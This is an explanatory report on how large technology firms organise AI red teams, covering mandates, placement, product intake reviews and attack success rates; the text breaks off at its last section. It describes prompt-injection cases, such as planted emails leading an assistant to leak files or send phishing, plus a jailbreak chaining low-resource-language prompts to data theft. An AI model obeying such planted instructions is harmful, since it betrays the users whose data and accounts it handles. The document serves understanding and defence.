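# How large technology firms organise their AI red teams: mandates, project length, escalation and release decisions

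## What an AI red team does and how it differs from other testing

An AI red team is a standing group inside a company that attacks the company's own AI models and products, or uses them as a careless customer might, to find failures before release. Its members write hostile prompts, tamper with documents a model will read, and hold long conversations with it while posing as ordinary users. They report the failures to the people who can fix them. Companies also use the name "red team" for several different jobs.

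The term "red team" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to attack classified systems as an enemy would and report the weaknesses they found. In computer security today, a red team tries, with permission, to break into a system that a blue team defends. It is usually easy to tell whether the red team succeeded, for example whether it reached the payroll server.

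AI developers borrowed the term "red team" from computer security and broadened its meaning. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to "red team" eight language models, programs that write replies to the text they receive. One challenge was to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this kind of work may involve no hacking.

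### What changes when the target is an AI system

Well-built software keeps its commands separate from the data it handles, but a language model receives both as one run of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any email or web page the user wants summarised. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text in the input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a job applicant adds a line to a CV, in white text on a white background, telling any AI screening tool to rank the candidate first. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the tool reads it and puts the CV at the top of the pile.

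Engineers can make such attacks harder, but nobody has a general solution. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's red team, advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information in its input.

AI red teams also have to account for chance. Microsoft's guidance for security staff explains that in conventional red teaming the same technique on the same input gives the same result, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that fails at first may succeed later. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

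Testers have to repeat attacks and count the successes because real attempts are not quite independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures for Anthropic's model from the security firm Gray Swan: strong injection attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given about 38% and 99%. Presumably repetition works on some weaknesses but not others. Newer models do much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5, with a success rate of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. On the same test, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within fifteen. An attacker who can send email for free can still make many more than fifteen attempts.

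Security testing looks for ways an attacker could steal data, take over a system or make it act against its user. For example, a tester logs in to an online shop as one customer and tries to get the shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address. Safety testing looks for harmful outputs or behaviour, whether or not anyone attacks the system. A tester might write to a chatbot as someone who has just lost a parent and cannot sleep, and check whether the replies would make matters worse. Microsoft's team has held similar conversations, playing users who were bereaved, wanted mental health advice or spoke of harming themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that when a hostile user and an innocent one receive the same harmful content, the innocent user's case is probably worse, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

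Safety findings are also harder to grade. Engineers can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw, explain it and agree on how serious it is. When a model gives a harmful reply, testers may not know how often the prompt would produce it, why it did so, or which similar prompts would do the same. Whether the reply counts as harmful may depend on a detailed written policy.

### Red teaming and benchmarking

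Here, "evaluation" means a repeatable measurement of a capability or risk. In the written part of a driving test, for example, candidates answer comparable questions under the same marking scheme, so an examiner can compare them. In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

"AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" is one of the eight lessons in the Microsoft paper. A benchmark makes it easy to compare many models on common data, but it covers only harms that someone thought of before writing the questions. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find kinds of harm that no dataset yet covers, or harms that arise only where a particular product is in use. In one project, Microsoft's testers wanted to know whether a model could run a scam by voice. They wrote a prompt that got the model to accept the scamming objective, then connected the model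 to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced a working demonstration of an automated phone scam, a risk that a score on a list of offensive questions would not have revealed.

Red teamers who adapt their attacks to a particular model can find weaknesses that a fixed test misses. In a government experiment, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in which a model handles work such as email and banking while exposed to planted text meant to divert it. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for the model and tried them on tasks they had held back for testing, which raised the success rate against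 the same model to 81%.

That history is a reason to be cautious about very good scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent, a program that operates web pages for its user, succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. How reassuring this is depends on who wrote the attacks and whether they could try them on Opus 5 while writing them. Open competitions let attackers adapt their attacks as they go. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and each model was successfully attacked at least once.

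Red teaming and automated evaluation support each other. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes how the first usually leads to the second. Experts describe a threat and probe for it ad hoc, then standardise their prompts as they learn what works. A language model then generates hundreds or thousands of variations, which the company can run as an automated evaluation on its next model. Microsoft divides the work between groups. Partner teams run the standard safety benchmarks, and when the red team finds a problem, it passes the case to a separate measurement team, which works out how much of a threat it is.

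### Three kinds of team under one name

Not all companies define AI red teaming the same way, but the work they call by that name falls into three kinds. A single team may do more than one kind, as Microsoft's does.

A security team attacks products that contain AI, targeting both the model, which an attacker might want to steal or turn against its user, and the ordinary software around it. In one Microsoft case, the weakness in an AI video-processing service was an outdated video component, not the AI. A malicious file could exploit the component to reach internal resources. The developers updated it and cut it off from the network.

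A content-safety team looks for harmful outputs, including abuse, dangerous advice, stereotypes and sexual material involving children. Anthropic calls its version Policy Vulnerability Testing and does it with outside specialists, including the child-protection group Thorn. For example, to test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's testers wrote prompts describing people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender, sent each prompt fifty times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

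A frontier team measures dangerous capabilities, meaning the harm a model could help a determined person do or could do by itself. Anthropic says its Frontier Red Team works on national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. The team tests models on hacking contests designed for people and compares their answers to laboratory problems with those of expert virologists. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports a small trial in which novices planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without. The newest model at the time gave its users some advantage, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Such results help show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a company promises further tests or safeguards.

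Microsoft's distinction doesn't fit frontier work well. Much of that work is called red teaming but is evaluation, in which testers use fixed tasks and compare scores across models. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which draws on a workshop with people from industry, government and universities, found the line between red teaming and capability elicitation (testing a system to learn what it can do) particularly unclear, and noted that people often use the terms interchangeably.

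### One product, three tests

Imagine an email assistant. It runs on a large language model, reads the user's inbox, summarises messages, searches the user's files and sends replies.

The security team would start by sending the assistant mail to see whether an instruction hidden in a stranger's message could make it put a malicious link in its summary or forward a private file. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents an email that could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant of this type, to leak data without a click from the recipient. In CAISI's experiments, testers tried to make an agent send a harmless note to an untrusted address, pass on a login code, and email phishing messages to everyone the user was due to meet that day. In the most elaborate task, the agent was to send away the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Across five such tasks, the attacks succeeded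 57% of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80% with twenty-five. The security team would also check routine matters, such as whether one employee's assistant can open another employee's mailbox. The team would probably not notice that the assistant drafts a breezy reply to a message about a death, because no attacker gains anything from that.

The content-safety team would notice harmful outputs. It would ask the assistant to write a threatening letter to a former partner, first bluntly and then under some pretext. It would feed in a friend's message that hints at suicide and check whether the summary reduces it to "wants to catch up". It would try several languages, and check whether the tone of a draft changes with the ethnicity that a sender's name suggests. But because this team reads outputs, it could miss a theft in which a file goes to a stranger while the user sees a polite,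 accurate summary.

The frontier team might never see the email assistant. It would test the underlying model, perhaps months earlier and with some safeguards switched off, to learn whether the model can break into a network unaided or guide a novice towards a weapon. Even if the model scored well below every threshold, the team would learn very little about the assistant's risk, which depends on which files it can open and whether it can send mail without asking. The same model can behave very differently from one setting to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

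So a company could truthfully say that its assistant "was red teamed" after doing only one of these three tests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was already complaining of a "lack of clarity" about the term in 2023. The words "safety" and "security" do not make clear which test a company means, because companies use them differently. Microsoft classes prompt injection as a security matter, while the report Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July 2026 puts it under "agentic safety".

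## Setting the mandate and placing the team in the company

The mandate a company gives its red team when setting it up largely determines which of these tests a product gets. The mandate covers what the team looks for, which department it belongs to, and what it does with the failures it finds.

Scope is the most basic choice in setting the mandate. A team that looks only for security flaws can recruit from the company's existing security staff and use their methods for grading bugs. If the team also looks for harmful behaviour, the company needs people from other professions and a written policy on what counts as harmful.

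The company also has to decide whether one central team should test everything or several teams should divide the work, and which department the testers should join. Security departments already know how to stage an attack with permission and keep the results confidential. Red teamers in a research lab can get access to a model early and work near the people who can retrain it. A red team inside a product group knows how customers use the product, but its manager may also be responsible for the launch date. Jen Weedon, who researches AI red teaming at Columbia University, says in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) that a red team's place in the organisation chart shapes its incentives.

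The company also has to decide whether red teamers fix the failures they find. They probably understand the attack better than anyone, but if they write the fix, they end up judging their own work and have less time to look for other failures. If they only report the failure, they depend on someone else to act.

### Microsoft: one team that finds failures and leaves the repairs to others

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft officially established its AI Red Team in 2018, out of existing red teaming work at the company. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, gives the same year in an April 2025 column for SC Media, *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, and calls the team the industry's first. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which draws on an interview with him, dates the launch to 2019. The earlier date has better support, since both the team's paper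 and its founder give it. The difference might arise because a team can exist officially for some months before it does much.

The original mandate was to make AI systems fail by any means necessary. In practice, the team worked on security, looking for ordinary software vulnerabilities and for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers had already made an image-recognition system mistake a panda for a gibbon, but Siva Kumar recalls that most of the industry was unconcerned. He saw his job as imitating hostile states and the well-funded hacking groups that work for them. He indicated to CSO Online that very few people worked in the field at the time.

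The mandate changed when Microsoft got early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022. The team had built its tools, catalogue of failures and procedures for models that sort or score inputs, so they didn't work for GPT-4, which wrote text. The likely attacker changed too. Many of the best-known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, came from curious people with spare time. The team now represents them with a persona it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth". It also had to consider people who meant no harm.

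Microsoft's AI red team added safety to its mandate and kept security. It defines its categories of harmful content with the company's Office of Responsible AI, following a company-wide standard. This settles some arguments about what counts as a failure in advance, and it means the testers don't set the standard alone.

The new scope changed whom the team hires. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that the team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, studied cognitive neuroscience and worked in national security strategy. The team needs such people because, for example, a security engineer can get a model to write out a method for spreading a toxin but may not know whether it would work. Languages matter too, and Siva Kumar writes in his column that team members are fluent in 17, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu.

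He doesn't give a headcount in either place, but he writes that 95% of the team speaks more than one language. If he calculated that figure and didn't just mean "nearly everyone", the team had at least 19 members, because no share of a smaller group rounds to 95%. The team's paper has 26 authors, which is consistent with that minimum, although some of them may work elsewhere in the company.

Microsoft acknowledges in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no single internal team can supply all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that testing now requires. It has given 18 university labs unconditional funding and is recruiting a network of outside specialists who can join projects directly.

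The strictest limit in the mandate is that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks. Microsoft gives product teams the resources to develop mitigations, the changes that lower those risks. For example, the developers updated the outdated video component. Microsoft describes red teaming as the first step, after which other groups measure, manage and govern the risks the team has found.

This division makes sense because one weakness may need several mitigations in different parts of a product, and the people who run the product will have to maintain them. Testers who had designed a filter themselves might also test it less rigorously. However, knowledge can get lost in the handover. A developer who receives a list of twenty successful prompts may block those twenty and leave the underlying weakness in place.

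Microsoft reduces that drawback by keeping the red team close to the developers. Conventional red teaming is often double-blind, meaning the attackers have no inside information and the defenders may not know an exercise is under way. In The AI Summit's *From Neuroscience to AI Security* (2025), Westerhoff describes her team as single-blind. It knows how the product works, takes part in its development, and advises the product team on designing safeguards. A red team can therefore help substantially with a repair without being responsible for it.

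Westerhoff also says that red teaming happens before mitigation, and compares it to an indicator light. Someone therefore has to test again once the mitigations are in place, because an attack on a product without them can't show whether they work.

The AI Red Team and Microsoft's conventional red team are separate organisations. Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO Online that they increasingly work together because AI agents combine the usual risks of software with those of AI. Agents are programs that take actions as well as write text, and he expects them to bring the two kinds of team together. Bryan, Siva Kumar and Westerhoff don't say which executive the AI team reports to, so outsiders can't tell from their accounts how far up the company a disagreement with a product team would go.

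### Google: separate teams for separate skills

Google divides the work between more teams. Its AI Red Team, announced in 2023, works alongside an older red team that attacks the company's conventional systems. The AI team has a security mandate, and its stated mission in *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) is to think like the people who would attack Google's AI, including spies, criminals, activists and malicious employees. A separate red team in Trust and Safety, the department that deals with misuse of Google's products, searches for abusive content, and the AI Red Team draws on its findings when planning attacks.

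Different teams could therefore be responsible for the same failure at Microsoft and Google. If an assistant gave a bereaved user cruel advice, Microsoft's AI Red Team would consider this part of its remit, whereas at Google it would more likely be a matter for Trust and Safety.

Daniel Fabian, Google's director of red teaming, said in Help Net Security's *Google’s AI Red Team* that Google separates its AI team from its conventional one because few people can both break into a corporate network and poison a machine learning model by tampering with the data it learns from. It is easier to hire the two kinds of specialist separately and pair them when a project needs both. In his fictional example, the conventional team tricks an employee to get into Google's internal systems, and the AI team uses that access to plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden weakness that the attacker can trigger later).

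This arrangement depends on the two teams cooperating, and Fabian was in charge of both. His remit was wider still in 2023, according to *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a set of slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues from that year's DEF CON conference. The slides list him as leader of Google's security, privacy and machine learning red teams.

One of his co-presenters, Mikel Rodriguez, led another team, ReBl (for red and blue), at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory. The name suggests that attackers and defenders worked in one group, unlike at Microsoft, but the slides don't describe how they divided the work. The slides date from 2023, and Google may have reorganised since.

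The slides are more useful on who does what. Brunner and colleagues distinguish "adversarial testing", in which someone tries individual prompts to see whether a model breaks a particular safety policy, from "red teaming", in which testers imitate a specific attacker from start to finish. Much of the Microsoft team's safety work would count as adversarial testing by this definition. Google's presenters match the kind of team to the target. The conventional red team may be enough for a product that offers a machine learning service to outside programmers. While researchers are still developing a model, the conventional team attacks the infrastructure and the supply chain, AI red teamers join the research to anticipate threats, and others run adversarial tests on the model itself. A finished product with a model inside it gets conventional red teaming, AI red teaming and adversarial testing.

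Like Microsoft's team, Google's AI Red Team hands its findings to others, whom Fabian listed as the staff who detect and respond to attacks, the teams that own the targeted systems, and Google's leadership. When a problem has no simple fix, the red teamers work with internal researchers to develop a new solution. Conventional measures, such as restricting what a model can access, often reduce the risk in the meantime. Google also tries to apply each lesson to other products with the same weakness.

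The team can't order anyone to do this, so it has to persuade them. The 2023 slides list "storytellers" among the roles of a machine learning red team, alongside adversary, sparring partner and provider of data. The team writes up each exercise as an attack narrative, an account of what the imaginary attacker wanted and how they got it. Fabian said these stories bring attention and investment to AI safety. A product manager who ignores a severity score may take more notice of a step-by-step account of how a stranger read a customer's email.

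### Meta: testers inside the lab that builds the models

Meta has explained much less about its arrangements. The clearest evidence is the by-line of its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026 with the company's newest family of models. It lists the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and an "AI Security Team". MSL stands for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops the models. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* also describes scientists at the Labs carrying out the safety tests before release.

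So at least some of Meta's red teamers work in the same division as the people who train its models. The name also puts red teaming next to alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. If this is one group with one manager, Meta has combined finding problems and fixing them, which Microsoft keeps separate. But it might equally be three groups that share a by-line. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), published under the same two team names, says that "we" defined, implemented and validated the mitigations, which could mean the two teams or all of Meta.

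These teams emerged from a year of reorganisation. Meta formed Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, after its Llama 4 model was poorly received, and put it under Alexandr Wang, former head of the data company Scale AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang led a reshuffle in August. Tech.co's *Sources Say Meta Is Considering Downsizing Its AI Division*, citing the New York Times, describes a split into four groups for research, superintelligence, products and infrastructure. Red teaming could plausibly have belonged in any of them.

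In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reports that the cuts spared TBD Lab, the new group that includes many of Meta's most expensive recruits. According to Parameter's *Meta lays off 600 employees from Superintelligence Labs AI unit*, the cuts affected research, infrastructure and product staff. It is unclear whether red teamers lost their jobs. Wang told employees that a smaller division would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. He wasn't writing about red teams, but a company that wants faster decisions might also want to skip independent safety reviews.

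In June 2026 Meta hired more people for this work, recruiting three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a startup whose products include automated red teaming. According to an internal memo cited in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), Bo Li and Dawn Song report to Nat Friedman, an executive at the Labs, and Sanmi Koyejo reports to Rob Fergus, who runs Meta's fundamental research lab. How these two reporting lines relate to the team in the Muse Spark by-line isn't public knowledge.

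Meta's two reports each name a contact, Summer Yue in April and Nathaniel Li in July, but a contact doesn't necessarily head the team, and the change may mean nothing. The record doesn't show how many people do the work, whether they also tested Meta's older Llama models, or who settles disputes between them and the people building the next model. The by-line does show that "red teaming" was still part of a named team's job after the reorganisations.

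### Anthropic's policy placement and the other developers

Unusually, Anthropic put its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, in its policy division under co-founder Jack Clark, while its other safety and security teams reported to technical leadership. Goldman writes that red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sit closer to technical security and research.

Logan Graham has run the team from the start. His CV for the US Congress dates his role to November 2022 (Graham, 2025), and he still held it in July 2026, when *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* reported his call for common rules (Revell, 2026). Graham told Goldman that his team protects society from the organisation's own products, whereas a conventional red team protects an organisation from outside attackers. Anthropic also instructs the team to publish its findings, and Graham said he knew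 of no other team with that explicit task. Microsoft's team published its process, tools and catalogue of failures from early on, but mainly to help others test their own systems. Anthropic wants to inform governments and the public about what its models can do.

The placement has drawn some suspicion. Weedon thought it probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how talk of safety "doubles as strategy". A team with a policy audience may have reason to favour findings that interest national security officials over duller ones that affect more users. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further, accusing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using safety to obtain rules that would hurt competitors. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". Clark said the placement was deliberate, because the team's evidence is supposed to guide public debate as well as company decisions.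 The team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models.

In March 2026 Anthropic moved the red team into a new body, the Anthropic Institute, together with its researchers on economics and on AI's effects on society. Public policy, including work on regulation and export controls, became a separate organisation under Sarah Heck. The red team is still under Clark, who leads the Institute, but it no longer shares a department with the people who argue for Anthropic's positions in Washington. Anthropic didn't give this separation as the reason for the move. *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*, an Anthropic job advertisement for 2026, still places the team in the policy organisation, probably because it predates the change.

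The team had 11 members in December 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the newsletter Ben's Bites, and about 15 by September 2025. They included three physicists and a bioengineering expert, although Graham said the quality he most wanted was "craftiness". The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI’s impact on society* reports that the whole Institute had around 30 people at its launch.

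Anthropic doesn't apply Microsoft's rule against fixing. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* includes prototype defences in the team's mission, and the job advertisement is for someone who will shape product, safeguards and training decisions. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a separate Safeguards team with a wider role, which writes policies, tests for harmful outputs, influences training and enforces the rules once a model is in use. The people who find a harmful reply can help prevent the next one, but they may be testing defences that their own colleagues built.

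Much less information is available on the remaining developers. OpenAI's red teaming feeds into its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model's capabilities call for more protection. CSO Online lists Nvidia among the companies with a dedicated AI red team but gives no details. It doesn't list Amazon, though Amazon may still have such a team. In the table, "not established" means that the sources listed beside it don't give the answer, though the company may have published it elsewhere.

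| Company | Home of the team | Scope | Named lead | Headcount | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Separate from the conventional red team; department not established | Security and safety | Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, founder; Tori Westerhoff, operations | Not established | CSO Online, June 2026; The AI Summit, July 2025 |
| Google | Red teaming group, beside the conventional red team | Security attacks on AI products; other teams cover content and research | Daniel Fabian | Not established | Fabian and Rosenblatt, March 2026 |
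| Meta | Superintelligence Labs, at least in part | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment | Not established | Not established | Meta, July 2026 |
| Anthropic (Frontier Red Team) | Anthropic Institute; formerly the policy division | Cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems | Logan Graham | About 15 in September 2025 | Goldman, September 2025; Anthropic, March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Close to technical security and research | Tests that inform the Preparedness Framework | Not established | Not established | Goldman, September 2025 |
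| Nvidia | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | CSO Online, June 2026 |
| Amazon | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | No entry in CSO Online's list, June 2026 |

### One central team or several

One argument for a central team is that the skills are scarce. A company with forty AI products can't hire a bioweapons specialist for each, but it can hire one and send them where they're needed. A central team also sees patterns that someone testing a single product or model would miss. While testing the Phi-3 family of models, Microsoft's red team noticed that the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but can also make it easier to jailbreak. Methods also go out of date quickly, and a lone tester in a product group would struggle to keep up. Westerhoff says that her team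 never does what it was doing three months earlier.

Putting different skills in one team helps it carry out attacks that require more than one kind of expertise. In one project, Microsoft's red teamers wrote prompts in a language for which the model had little training data, and got it to reveal the names of internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, which sent out users' private data when they ran it. A tester who knew only about languages would have stopped after getting an odd reply, while a conventional security tester might never have tried the prompt. Google can mount the same kind of attack, but it has to bring its separate teams together first.

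A central team's main weakness is that it doesn't know the product well. Suppose a company builds an assistant that summarises hospital records. In the hospital's software, a blank allergy field means that nobody has asked the patient, but the assistant reports it as "no known allergies", which is dangerous. A visiting red teamer would probably miss the error because the sentence reads naturally, while someone who had worked on the software for a year would spot it immediately.

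Product teams can also act faster, because they don't have to wait for a group that serves the whole company. As the number of products grew, Microsoft's red team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built a tool called PyRIT to automate part of the work. Automation shortens the wait for tests of attacks that the team already understands, but it helps less with the hospital record, where the hard part is recognising the failure.

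Independence is harder to judge from an organisation chart. A central team doesn't usually answer to the manager whose product is late, so it can report bad news more easily. But Westerhoff's team has inside information and describes itself as helping product development. People who work closely with developers for weeks may come to share their optimism. A double-blind team keeps its distance from developers but has less inside information. Google's division by skill has a different weakness, because each team can be independent of the product and still assume that an unusual case belongs to another team.

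For a company with many products, the best arrangement is probably a central team for difficult attacks and rare expertise, with testers in the product groups for routine checks and local knowledge. Microsoft already does something like this when partner teams run the standard benchmarks. This argument rests on reasoning and the companies' descriptions of themselves. Better evidence would be a count of the serious failures each arrangement caught before launch and of those customers found afterwards.

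### When the mandate is weak

The clearest sign of a weak mandate is a finding that nobody is responsible for fixing. For example, a red team might test a travel company's booking assistant and find that it reveals another customer's itinerary to anyone who asks in Welsh. The product group says the model should have refused, and sends the report to the model group. The model group replies that the product group should never have given the assistant access to other people's bookings. Both are right, but six weeks later neither has fixed the problem.

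Brunner and colleagues guard against this by naming the remediation teams, who will make the repairs, at the start of a project, when they also set its goals and involve the leadership. Managers accept responsibility for possible flaws much more readily at this stage, when nobody knows how embarrassing or expensive the findings will be, than for a real flaw in the week before launch.

The team responsible for fixing a flaw also needs staff and time, which Microsoft gives its product teams. If a company copied only the rule that the red team doesn't fix what it finds, the red team would write good reports but very few of the flaws would be fixed. The red team would probably notice the problem when it began finding the same flaw in one product after another.

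Gaps in scope can be just as damaging, and they are harder to see because they produce no reports. If a security team ignores harmful replies and a content team ignores anything involving an attacker, nobody may test whether a planted email can make an assistant send abuse to its user's colleagues. A reorganisation can suddenly create such gaps. When a company splits a division in four, as Meta did, somebody has to check that each open finding and each kind of test still has a person responsible for it.

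The reporting line matters most when a finding threatens something the company wants. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the real test of Anthropic's seriousness would be whether it put its business interests second to concerns raised by its policy team. He added that this depended on who was in charge. A written mandate can reduce that dependence a little by specifying which executive receives a serious finding, how soon they must answer, and who can stop a launch. An employee can check whether the mandate works by taking the worst finding from a year ago and asking who had to respond and what they did.

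## Choosing which products and models to test

Even a red team with a strong mandate can test only a small part of what a large company launches. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026. The company's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations (its term for projects) in 2025. Microsoft therefore has to choose which launches most need expert testing. Wrongly leaving a product out is hard to notice, because the red team has no findings on products it never tests.

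### Microsoft's intake questions

An employee who wants to launch a generative AI product at Microsoft first answers a few factual questions about it. Software uses the answers to assign a risk level and a matching list of requirements, and specialists in responsible AI advise the employee's team on meeting them.

Factual questions suit people who aren't experts in risk. An engineer knows whether the product can send a message without a person's approval, and a reviewer can check the answer. To answer "Is this product high-risk?", the engineer has to guess what the reviewers mean by risk while also worrying about a launch date.

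When the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft sent its engineering teams questions to detect them. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the questions stayed in the intake tool for new systems. The answers can end a project, because company policy forbids teams to build anything for a banned use.

A launch gets a closer look, which Microsoft calls a Sensitive Use review, if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

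- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as software that decides who gets healthcare first could;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory could;
- restrict or undermine human rights, as camera software in public places could if it limited people's right to assemble.

The factory alarm meets the criteria even though its purpose is to protect people, presumably because workers will rely on it and it may fail. Because the criteria also cover "foreseeable use or misuse", a team can't avoid review by describing a harmless purpose if customers will obviously use the product for something else.

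All three criteria concern what a product could do to people, and a product doesn't have to be technically advanced to meet them. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly note that the same language model could help someone write stories or summarise patients' records, and that the second use is clearly riskier. A company that sent only its newest models to the red team would not test an older model used in a hospital.

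Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs the Sensitive Use reviews. Its reviewers have backgrounds in fields such as engineering, law and social science, and they often add requirements beyond the company's standard ones. They have handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 that arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% of that year's cases involved systems that Microsoft was building for particular customers.

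### From review to red team

Microsoft reserves its AI Red Team for its highest-risk systems and for new technologies that could have a large impact. Some models qualify by category. In 2024 the team tested every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, and every release in Microsoft's own Phi family. Frontier models also undergo tests tied to capability thresholds. Product teams also red team their own systems, using tools and guidance from the AI Red Team.

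A Sensitive Use review can bring in the central team. Before Microsoft launched Copilot Voice, a spoken version of its chatbot, in October 2024, the reviewers organised attacks by internal and external red teams. The testers attacked the finished product and the OpenAI model underneath it, with and without extra safeguards. One risk was that the system would imitate a real person's voice, so the developers blocked any output that differed too much from the voices on offer.

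Other sensitive products get different tests. Smart Impression drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report. Microsoft checked it with automated evaluations and had practising radiologists look for errors, such as a finding that wasn't in the original report. Microsoft doesn't mention any red teaming of Smart Impression. That may have been sensible, since the most likely harm was an error that a busy doctor missed, and radiologists are better than hackers at spotting such errors. For Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records, the product team did its own red teaming, and more than 250 clinicians helped to evaluate the answers.

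Microsoft gives a fuller account of Copilot Cowork, an agent inside its Microsoft 365 office software. If asked to arrange a meeting and email the agenda, Cowork does both through the user's calendar and Outlook account. It qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of these agentic features.

It isn't clear which of the three criteria an office agent meets. The review programme also covers emerging technologies, and in 2025 it began to examine new capabilities, including agents that operate a computer, before formal policy covered them. Novelty alone may therefore be a reason for review. But being an agent can't be enough to prompt a Sensitive Use review. Agents were involved in about 30% of the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases (roughly 750) and a little over 30% of the 450 Sensitive Use cases (about 140). If Microsoft counted agents the same way both times, and each review covered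 one release, only about one in five agentic releases had a Sensitive Use review.

For Cowork, the reviewers worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks, which were jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content and unreliable work. The product's developers then designed tests for those risks and measured how well Cowork resisted attacks, whether it avoided harmful outputs, and whether it stuck to its task and to relevant documents. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figures or point of comparison. It is unclear whether the red team attacked Cowork itself or only helped to decide what the developers should test.

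The developers added several mitigations. Cowork can't open anything its user can't, it warns the user about suspected injections, and it won't assess an individual employee's performance. It also asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. That exception saves some clicks, but a tester should examine it closely, because a user who begins with "reply to everyone who's waiting for an answer" may have approved a dozen emails without reading them.

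Microsoft released Cowork in stages, first through its Frontier programme in late March 2026 and then for general use in June. A staged release partly makes up for mistakes in choosing what to test, because fewer people encounter a flaw that the testers missed. It works better for ordinary errors than for attacks, because early customers will soon notice if an agent books meetings on the wrong day, but a criminal may not bother to attack a product until many companies use it.

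### How many launches get an operation

Microsoft has published counts of its reviews and its red team operations, but for different periods.

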